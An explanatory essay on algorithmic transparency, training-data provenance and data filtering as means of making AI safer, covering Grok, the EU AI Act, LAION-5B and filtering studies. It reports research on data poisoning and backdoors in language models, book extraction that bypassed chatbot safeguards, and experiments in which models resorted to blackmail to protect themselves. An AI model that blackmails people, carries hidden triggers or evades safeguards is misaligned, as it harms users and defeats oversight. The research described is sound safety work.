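# Algorithmic transparency and responsible data use as tools for making AI safer

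## What transparency and data rules are meant to do

Algorithmic transparency means disclosing information about an AI system to someone outside the company that developed it. Responsible data use means following rules about where a developer may get data, whose consent or licence it needs, and what it has to remove. Both ideas have moved from academic proposals into law, notably in the European Union and California, and their supporters expect them to make AI safer.

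What people want to know about a model depends on who they are, so information that answers one person's question may not answer another's. The company xAI develops Grok, a family of models that powers a chatbot on the social network X. In December 2025, after X rolled out an AI image-editing option, the manga illustrator Boichi stopped posting art there, objecting to his work being "used, learned from, or exploited without my consent or proper compensation", as Iikura-Gross reported in *Dr. Stone's Boichi, Other Artists Stop Posting Art on X (Formerly Twitter)* (2026). An illustrator in that position wants to know whether particular drawings were used in training. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2025), opened an inquiry in April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train Grok. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report,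 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, asked what tests the company had run and whether it had run them properly, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

### The basic terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as a bank's hand-written formula for scoring loan applicants. A model is an algorithm whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted by working through examples. The examples used at every stage of training are called training data, and they can include text, images, audio, video and other material.

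Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, the terms on which the developer obtained it, and any changes to it. For a drawing, the record would include the website it came from, the artist, any licence that covers training, and any cropping or captioning. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter definition that covers sourcing, creation and licensing.

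Training data provenance concerns the data used to build a model, while the labelling rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply to its output, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* divide the duties between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. Providers must design their systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated or manipulated content. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also disclose deepfakes, and any AI-written text on a matter of public interest if no human has reviewed it. Providers of systems already on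 the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, according to the law firm Bristows in *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. These marks help viewers judge a picture, but Boichi could not use them to find out whether his drawings had trained the model that made it.

### Four practices that share a name

People use "transparency" for at least four practices, and a developer can do any one of them without the others.

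The easiest way for a developer to be transparent is to publish a document, but the developer decides what goes in it. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) distinguish releasing original material, such as minutes or datasets, from publishing a curated account of material that stays hidden. They worry that a curated account lets the organisation under scrutiny control what everyone else sees, with no outside check. Published documents can still be useful. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found that the statements served their administrative purpose of identifying who governs an agency's AI, but concluded that they "cannot substitute for system-level assurance mechanisms", meaning checks on the systems themselves.

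Explaining a decision is much narrower, because the explanation is owed to one person and covers one outcome. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes one method that the official notes accept, which is to report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. The applicant may learn, for example, that a short employment history counted against them, but not how the lender built the model or how it treats anyone else.

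A developer can also give access to the model or the data. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024), reading an algorithm's code and weights would at least reveal whether it uses race, gender or religion directly, but it may not reveal a neutral-looking variable that stands in for race, or a bias that came from the training data. It can also make an algorithm look discriminatory when the developer included race to correct for biased data. Yoo therefore also wants information about the data and the pre-release testing, and continued evaluation once the system is in use. Access to data also comes in degrees, from a yes-or-no answer about one document to the whole dataset.

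Finally, a developer can submit to an audit, in which someone outside the team that built the system examines it or the developer's claims about it. Unlike the reader of a published document, the examiner can choose at least some of the questions. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) worked with an external auditor on an AI recruitment tool before a municipality integrated it into its hiring. They used interviews and participatory design to map what information would exist at each point in the process and who could access it.

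### Who is asking

That exercise led them to a definition that fits the Grok case well. They define transparency as a relation between a system and a person in a particular role. The system is transparent to that person to the degree that it can answer their legitimate questions, meaning those they need answered to exercise a right or meet a responsibility in that role. This depends on whether the part of the information network the person can reach is enough to settle those questions. A rejected candidate may ask why they were rejected, a recruiter how the tool produced its scores, and an auditor whether all candidates were treated equally. Answering the candidate requires information from both the vendor, which knows how the tool scores people, and the employer, which knows what it did with the score.

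Four audiences matter most for AI rules. Members of the public want to know whether to trust or use a product. People affected by a decision want to know about their own case, but may not get an answer. Busuioc and colleagues recount that an algorithm Dutch tax authorities used in assessing childcare benefits disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and that officials told those who challenged it that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Regulators ask whether someone has broken the law, and can usually demand documents and impose penalties. Auditors need enough access to run tests, but often have no power to act on the results.

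These audiences need not all see the same material. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests reserving demographic data about users for auditors and agencies. Journalists, academics and campaign groups can act as what Busuioc and colleagues call "fire alarms", reading disclosures on behalf of people who lack the time or expertise and drawing attention to problems.

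Some evidence suggests that current transparency practices serve experts better than users. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts and referrals, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

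### Informing and constraining

All four transparency practices give someone information, while rules on data use require or forbid an action, whether or not anyone outside the organization hears about it.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) describes a recent example. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages, which their AI agents could reach once a user connected a messaging account. The regulator told them this would break the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and they committed not to do it. This outcome did not depend on the public reading any disclosures. California's training-data law, AB 2013, instead requires developers of generative AI to state whether their datasets include personal information, but does not itself stop them from using it.

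Transparency rules and data rules depend on each other. A data rule can only be effective if somebody can see the data, or at least the records. The Irish statement doesn't name the companies, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they are keeping their word.

"Safety" has to be a broad term to cover what these laws are for. It includes catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. Nolan mentions experiments in which leading models, left with few options, frequently resorted to blackmail to protect their interests. Safety also includes discrimination, as in the Dutch case, privacy violations, and illegal content. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a further inquiry into X over the apparent use of Grok's image features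 to create sexualised images of real people, including children. A rule can reduce one of these harms without affecting the others, so requiring lenders to give rejected applicants their reasons, for example, does nothing to prevent the misuse of AI to make biological weapons.

Protecting copyright is one of the main motives behind data-disclosure laws, so it often comes up alongside safety. But it is not clearly a safety goal, because an unlicensed drawing in a dataset may wrong the illustrator without making the model any more dangerous.

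### The disclosure argument

The idea of labeling AI comes from food. According to Shen and colleagues, nutrition labels became widespread in the United States from 1973, when the Food and Drug Administration proposed a standard format because shoppers wanted better information about processed food. AI researchers applied the idea to data, most literally in "Dataset Nutrition Labels", which aimed to help people avoid incomplete or biased training data. Similarly, datasheets for datasets record where a dataset came from and what it contains, and model cards document a trained model. The "system cards" that leading developers release with their most powerful models are similar, and cover dangerous capabilities as well as performance. Academics who advocated such labels helped bring about the data-disclosure rules in AB 2013 and the EU AI Act, though food labels themselves have been weakly enforced.

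The label carries an argument with it, which people seldom spell out. For required disclosure to make AI safer, and to be worth having, six things need to be true:

1. Relevance: what developers must disclose bears on the harm.
2. Compliance: developers disclose it.
3. Accuracy: what they disclose is true, and someone can check it.
4. Use: someone able to act on the information understands it and uses it.
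5. Response: developers respond in a way that lowers the harm.
6. Acceptable cost: the disclosure does not cost more than it is worth.

The case of LAION-5B, in which the first five roughly held, shows how they fit together. LAION-5B is a public index of billions of online images and captions that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the index by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so nobody had to look at the pictures. The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION, the organisation behind the index, took it down. ABC News reported in *Child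 abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that researchers later deleted more than 2,000 links.

Finding and removing the links depended on each of these premises. If LAION had published only the number of images and their file formats, the information would have had no bearing on the abuse material. If it had published nothing, Stanford would have had nothing to search. If it had only stated that it had filtered out illegal images, the statement could have been false and nobody outside could have shown it. If no one with access to the fingerprint databases had taken an interest, the links would have stayed public and undetected. If LAION had not acted on the findings, the problem would have been known but not addressed. Even the actual response was partial, since deleting a link does not change a model that has already learned from the image.

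LAION published its index by choice, so the example doesn't test a legal duty, but it does show that the same openness can serve quite different readers. The illustrator Sarah Andersen sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and a third-party search site indicated that some of her work was in the training data. That helped persuade a court to let her case proceed without a list of the specific works, according to the National Law Review's *AI Copyright Infringement Suit Proceeds in California District Court*. Acting on information can be slow, though. The hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial is now due in February 2027, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026).

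Transparency rules assume that people will act on what is disclosed, but the case of xAI's Grok suggests they may not. xAI published a safety framework that capped a model's rate of dishonesty on a particular test at 50%. A week later it released a coding model whose model card listed a rate of 71.9%, according to a critical essay, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI defended the release by saying that people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. The release went ahead even though the relevant numbers were public and a critic read them.

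The first five premises all have to hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, and assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a regulator that checks whether disclosures are accurate will also notice who has failed to file one.

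Disclosure might also work before anyone reads it. When the US Senate considered the credit law in 1976, it reasoned that lenders who knew they would have to explain their decisions would be discouraged from discriminating. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* quotes an officer at one lender on the question that developers then have to ask themselves: "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" Developers may respond this way even if nobody ever reads the disclosure, but they have to believe that someone might and that a false answer would carry some risk. This route therefore relaxes the premise that someone uses the disclosure, but accuracy is still necessary.

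Critics and defenders of disclosure often agree about where it fails but disagree about why. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in current data rules: the required information does not match the stated goal, nobody enforces the requirement or verifies the answers, and disclosure does not change what developers do or what the public understands. Busuioc and colleagues would count much of that last gap as a failure of accountability, the process in which a court, parliament or regulator questions the information and imposes consequences. They see transparency as a necessary first step that is unfairly criticized for not being enough on its own. If they are right, the remedy for ignored disclosures is to strengthen the bodies that should be reading them. Someone who doubts that those bodies will ever have the staff or the powers has more reason to prefer rules that constrain developers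 directly.

The premise that disclosure's drawbacks are acceptable differs from the other five because, if it is false, disclosure might still make AI safer but a law requiring it could be a bad one. Disclosure can expose trade secrets, and Yoo notes that a US government may owe the owner compensation if it forces their release. Developers also cite security, privacy and the risk of lawsuits.

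## How training data affects safety, and what responsible data use requires

A law requiring developers to disclose their training data can make AI safer only if the data affects how dangerous a model is. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train one model with hazardous text and another without it, then compare what the two models learned.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

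Language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller set of chosen examples, partly so that they refuse dangerous requests. But refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and if a developer releases the weights for anyone to download, users can fine-tune the refusals away. Developers who filter the pretraining data are trying to keep the model from learning that knowledge at all.

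In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on text related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strict filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the innocuous ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

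The researchers tested the models on a public set of exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others. On subjects other than biology, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to break one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

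It's hard to say how much protection this gives in practice. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and running it longer would not cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power, since the harmless documents and questions in their study cost other researchers over $200,000 to put together.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text. The models got worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but largely kept their performance on other proteins, and strict filtering worked better as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. However, fine-tuning on sequences from the missing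 viral families restored the lost performance, and the computing for even the largest model cost about $80. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. The fine-tuning results suggest that this justification is weak if an attacker can easily get the removed data.

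The large AI companies have also tried filtering. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above the 25% expected from random guessing. They found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. However, the unfiltered model's score was not far above chance, so the result is a poor guide to how the same filter would affect a more capable model.

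The same experiment showed that a filter can do well in a preliminary test and still not help in real training. One classifier was the best at recognising harmful documents when tested on examples that a language model had written for the purpose. But when the team added it as a second check in real training, the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained with no filter. OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for hazardous biology, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), but readers cannot tell whether a filter worked if they know only that it was used.

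Some evidence suggests that filtering training data will work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. With tokens removed, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both effects grew with model size, though 1.8 billion parameters is small compared with the models most people use.

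Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, however good the classifier is. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model that can search the web may recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented the models from using the supplied text. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

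### Filtering out behaviour

Filtering training data has been much less successful against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because precise facts about a pathogen appear in few sources, while a model can learn to be abusive, or to go along with a bad request, from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

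In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the stage of training at which Google's Gemini learns from example answers, often written by another model, the "teacher". Gemini had picked up some odd traits at this stage, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers found small sets of prompts for which using a different teacher's answers removed these traits, but deleting the same prompts from the dataset did not. They still do not know what in the remaining data carries the behaviour.

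Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. A dataset's effect can also depend on what a developer mixes with it. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned only on bad examples gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like a model without that training. After they added clean examples, the rate under one particular instruction rose to 16%. These were small models and the researchers had constructed the datasets themselves, but a developer who approves datasets one at a time could miss an effect like this.

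### Planted documents

Anyone can publish text on the web where a developer is likely to collect it for training. Doing this to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning. Security researchers worry in particular about backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a specific feature, such as a phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that feature, so a model with a backdoor can look normal.

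Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That would make large models harder to poison, because even a tiny percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the assumption was wrong, at least for the attack they tested. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Planting 100 documents was not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

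The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, a behaviour the researchers chose because it is easy to measure during pretraining. More harmful behaviours may be harder to plant. In a separate experiment with another harmless behaviour, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Newer work is less encouraging about whether training on clean data removes a backdoor. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic planted instructions in 0.1% of a model's pretraining text, and the backdoor survived the usual later stages of training on only clean data, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026). Agents built on the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test prompts, but the researchers counted a success if the command appeared even once in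 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Larger models were more vulnerable. The planted share was hundreds of times larger than in the experiment with 250 documents, so it remains unclear how few documents would be enough to create a backdoor that survives clean training.

Checking a sample of a large dataset is unlikely to catch a few hundred planted documents. If 250 of a dataset's 100 million documents were planted, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them. Provenance records may be more useful, since they let a developer leave out sources that strangers can edit, or find everything that came from a source once someone reports a problem with it.

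### Illegal images

Some training material is illegal to possess or share. Stanford researchers investigating the LAION-5B dataset found that developers had trained models on actual images of child abuse. Many people who work against child abuse had previously thought that image generators produced abusive pictures by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photos of children, Fortune (2023) reported. The finding gave developers another way to address the problem, because they can look for illegal images and remove them before training.

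The discovery also depended partly on luck. According to a second report in Fortune (2023), the investigator, David Thiel, started looking after someone in the field passed on a tip from a researcher who had noticed suspicious keywords in a public dataset's image descriptions. Stanford scanned only LAION's data, so other public datasets may contain similar images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION withdrew an older, smaller dataset along with LAION-5B, and put LAION-5B back online the following year with thousands of links removed.

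### What counts as using data responsibly

People who call for responsible data use usually want some combination of a lawful source, consent, a licence, a way to opt out, representative data, and the removal of illegal or hazardous material. Each of these requirements is difficult to apply in some cases.

**Lawful source.** A developer should obtain its copy of the data legally, even if the law allows it to train on that data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal judge ruled that training the Claude models on books was fair use, a legal exception that makes a licence unnecessary. But the judge also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

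**Consent.** The people described in the data should have agreed to its use. Private messages are a hard case, because a user who connects an inbox to an AI agent can agree on their own behalf but not for everyone who has written to them. The GDPR does not always require consent. A company can instead rely on a "legitimate interest" in using the data, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by querying a model whether the people described in its data consented.

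Training material should carry a licence in which its owner permits its use on stated terms, but those terms often get lost. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, licence information was missing for more than 70% of them, and error rates in the listed licences exceeded 50%. Datasets are often assembled from other datasets, so a mistake in one spreads to those built from it. Someone may also release a collection of news articles under a permissive licence without owning any of them. A developer who complies with that licence still lacks the publishers' permission.

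Data owners should be able to opt out of having their data used for training. On the web, they mostly do this with robots.txt, a plain text file kept at a standard address on a website. The site's owner uses it to list automated programs, called crawlers, by name and specify which pages each should avoid. A newspaper can use it to admit a search engine's crawler and turn away an AI company's.

The file is only a request, and a crawler can still download the page. The law can add some force. In the EU, copyright owners can use a machine-readable notice to reserve their online works from commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. But a developer still has to identify the reservation and choose to comply, or someone has to catch the developer's failure to do so.

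Many website owners have started restricting the use of their content as training data. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined about 14,000 web domains used in common training datasets, including C4, a large collection of English web text. It found that within one year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off at least 5% of all the tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. When the websites' terms of service were also counted, about 45% of C4 was restricted.

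Robots.txt works badly for individuals. An illustrator such as Boichi can use it to block crawlers from a personal website, but when a fan reposts a drawing on another site, that site's robots.txt applies instead. A new restriction also doesn't affect copies that developers already have, such as the text in C4, which dates from 2019.

Training data should represent the people and situations the system will deal with. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers also found that standard collections of face photographs consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people.

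Article 10 of the EU AI Act turns this demand into law for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness. The data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must account for the place and setting in which people will use the system. They must also keep track of how they collected and labelled the data, and check it for gaps and for biases that could endanger health and safety or lead to discrimination. As passed in 2024, the article let providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they could not detect and correct bias without it.

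"Sufficiently representative" has a clear meaning for a system with one job. A hospital's tool for reading X-rays, for example, should be trained on data from patients like those it will be used on. A general-purpose model has no such reference population, and Article 10 does not apply to those models as such. Accurate data can also be biased. A model trained on a complete and correct record of a company's hiring over thirty years would learn the company's past prejudices, which is why the article requires providers to examine data for bias as well as errors.

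Cleaning data can also make it less representative. One common filter keeps only documents that a program recognises as English. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied this filter to a sample of the web in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, and it kept 28.2% of the text.

**Removal of illegal or hazardous material.** Nobody has a legitimate reason to keep abuse images in a dataset. Dual-use science is much harder to deal with, because the virology that could help someone design a pathogen also helps others make vaccines. Anthropic therefore calls filtering "a blunt instrument" in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. With filtering, a company that wanted one model for vetted biosecurity laboratories and another for the public would have to train both from scratch. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a way to store each hazardous subject in its own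 part of a model, which the developer can then keep or delete. A single training run with four such subjects produced a model that could be set up in 16 ways. The method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not used it in any of its products and says it may never do so.

Researchers also disagree about whether knowing less about a hazardous subject makes a model better at refusing questions about it. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a model refuses more precisely the more it knows about the subject, so it is better to mark dangerous sentences during training than to remove them. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models responded better to refusal training than unfiltered ones. The two studies may have measured different things. It is probably easy to teach a model to refuse every question on a subject it knows nothing about,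 but to refuse only the dangerous ones, it must be able to tell them from closely related harmless ones.

Filtering also requires someone to decide what counts as hazardous. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the tools that remove weapons knowledge can just as well remove historical events or political views. Filtering a public dataset can also affect other developers' models without their knowledge. This seems a good reason for developers to disclose what they filter out, at least by subject, even if publishing the exact list would help people looking for dangerous material.

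Developers may not keep filtering as much as they do now. At present they discard most web text because they consider it low quality. Mohri and colleagues found that, given enough computing power, their models did best with no filter, and that even documents with the words in random order were of some use. They estimate that, for a very large crawl of the web, training without a filter may become the best option at around 10³⁰ computing operations, far beyond current training runs. They studied quality filters and did not test for dangerous knowledge, so their results are not an argument against removing it. But a developer with no commercial reason to filter would have to do it purely for safety.

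### Orders to delete a model

Making a company delete wrongly obtained data may not be enough, since it can keep profiting from what it built with the data. The US Federal Trade Commission has therefore ordered some companies to delete their algorithms as well. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. In 2022 the agency reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected information from children without their parents' permission.

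These orders suited small, specialised systems that a company had built from its own users' data. A large language model learns from billions of documents, and an engineer cannot find and erase a single one of them in its weights. The reliable way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it. A regulator would have to decide whether one company's wrongly obtained posts, perhaps a tiny fraction of the data, justify destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that many people use.

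"Unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, would be a cheaper remedy if they worked. Rathi and Radford report that current methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning to recover the knowledge. Anthropic's removable parts would help only with subjects that the developer had set apart before training, and a particular person's photos or messages are unlikely to be among them. If the developer has released the weights, no order can reach every copy. In the *Bartz* settlement, which reflects some of these difficulties, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy the models.

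### Reducing danger and protecting rights

A dataset can meet most of these demands and still be hazardous. The biology text that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out was largely scientific writing. If a developer bought every paper from its publisher, with every author's consent, the model would learn as much about pathogens as if the developer had taken the papers without asking. Copying a million recipes without permission would not make a model more dangerous.

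Of the requirements for responsible data use, removing hazardous material from training data does the most to prevent catastrophic misuse. Rules on lawful sources, licences and opt-outs mainly protect the data's owners. Requiring consent protects people's privacy but doesn't affect whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Representative data matters for both safety and rights, because a medical tool trained on data from few patients with dark skin may injure such patients as well as treat them unfairly.

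The demands can also conflict. If careful publishers opt out and careless or malicious ones don't, the remaining text will be less representative of what people write, and planted documents will make up a larger share of it. Since it takes so few planted documents to poison a model, the larger share may matter less than losing sources that a developer had some reason to trust.

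## Which disclosure serves which purpose, and whether it can be checked

A developer could accurately publish its dataset's size, file types and suppliers, and Boichi would still not know whether his drawings were included. The argument for disclosure holds only if developers reveal information relevant to the harm and someone can check whether it is true. Both conditions depend on how close the disclosure comes to revealing the data itself.

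### Levels of data disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures by what the developer hands over. A description of the dataset reveals the least. It covers how many items the dataset has, what kinds of source they came from, whether they include personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned or filtered them. A description of the supply chain adds how the developer got the data. It can cover who collected the data, under what licence, whether people consented, which vendors were involved, and how much the data labellers were paid.

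The remaining levels give someone access to the data. A membership query lets a person submit a document, such as a web page or a book, and learn whether it is in the dataset. A developer can also release a sample of the data or let people inspect all of it.

The table matches some purposes to the lowest level of disclosure that would serve them.

| Purpose | Lowest level that serves it | Basis |
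|---|---|---|
| Learning whether the data includes personal information | Descriptions of the dataset and its supply chain | Shen and colleagues |
| Finding one's own name or work | Membership queries | Shen and colleagues |
| Judging whether the data is representative | A large random sample, or full access | Shen and colleagues |
| Detecting test questions in the training data | Membership queries | Shen and colleagues |
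| Confirming that hazardous material was removed | Membership queries for known documents, full access for the rest | Inferred from the rows above |
| Detecting planted documents | Full access, with provenance records | Inferred from the rows above |

The last rows extend Shen and colleagues' reasoning to two safety purposes they do not cover, hazardous knowledge and data poisoning. An auditor cannot confirm from a description of a filter that hazardous text is gone. An expert body could keep a private list of the most worrying papers and ask whether each one is in the dataset, much as Stanford's investigators compared LAION's images with databases of image fingerprints. That would catch any listed paper the filter had missed, but finding unlisted hazardous text would require searching the whole dataset. An auditor could also test the model for hazardous knowledge, which bears more directly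 on safety.

Planted documents are harder to find. A membership query doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know which text to ask about, and if only a few hundred documents were planted, a sample will almost certainly miss them. The auditor would need the whole dataset and its provenance records.

Current laws mostly require only descriptions of training data. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to say whether a dataset includes copyrighted material. Copyright covers a work from the moment someone creates it, so the answer for almost any model trained on the web is yes, and an individual author learns very little about whether their own work was used. Membership queries are meant to show whether a specific work is in the training data, but Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires them. These queries can be costly and may reveal how a developer prepares its data.

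More access doesn't always make a disclosure relevant. An auditor with a company's full dataset could measure how well it represents the company's customers. But that wouldn't establish whether the model treats people fairly, because a developer can give extra weight to examples from a small group during training, and a model can be biased even if its data is representative. Testing the model may reveal more about its fairness.

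A disclosure can be inaccurate because the developer lists data it did not use or leaves out data it did. Omissions are much harder to catch, since an author can check for a particular book but nobody can check for every text the developer might have left out.

### Getting a model to recite

An outsider with no access to the data can ask the model to continue a passage and see whether it reproduces the original. A long word-for-word match is very unlikely to happen by chance.

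Extracting memorised text works well for a few famous books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that they could recover nearly the whole text from its first few words.

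Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, so a failed attempt to extract it is harder to interpret. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four such systems, bypassing the safeguards where necessary. In their best attempts at the same Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Across eleven copyrighted books, most experiments recovered 10% or less. The team had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised, so they would probably have recovered less of a typical book.

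An author learns little when a model fails to reproduce their book on request, since the model may have trained on the book without memorising it, or may have memorised it and refused. Even if the model does reproduce the text, it may have learned it from quotations or from copies on fan sites, and the output doesn't show whether a copy used in training was pirated or purchased.

### Statistical membership tests

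A membership test checks for signs that a language model was trained on a particular document. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training on a document usually raises the probabilities of the tokens in it. The test measures how well the model predicts the document and flags it if the predictions are unusually good. Some documents, such as standard contracts, are easy to predict even without training on them, so stronger tests compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on the document.

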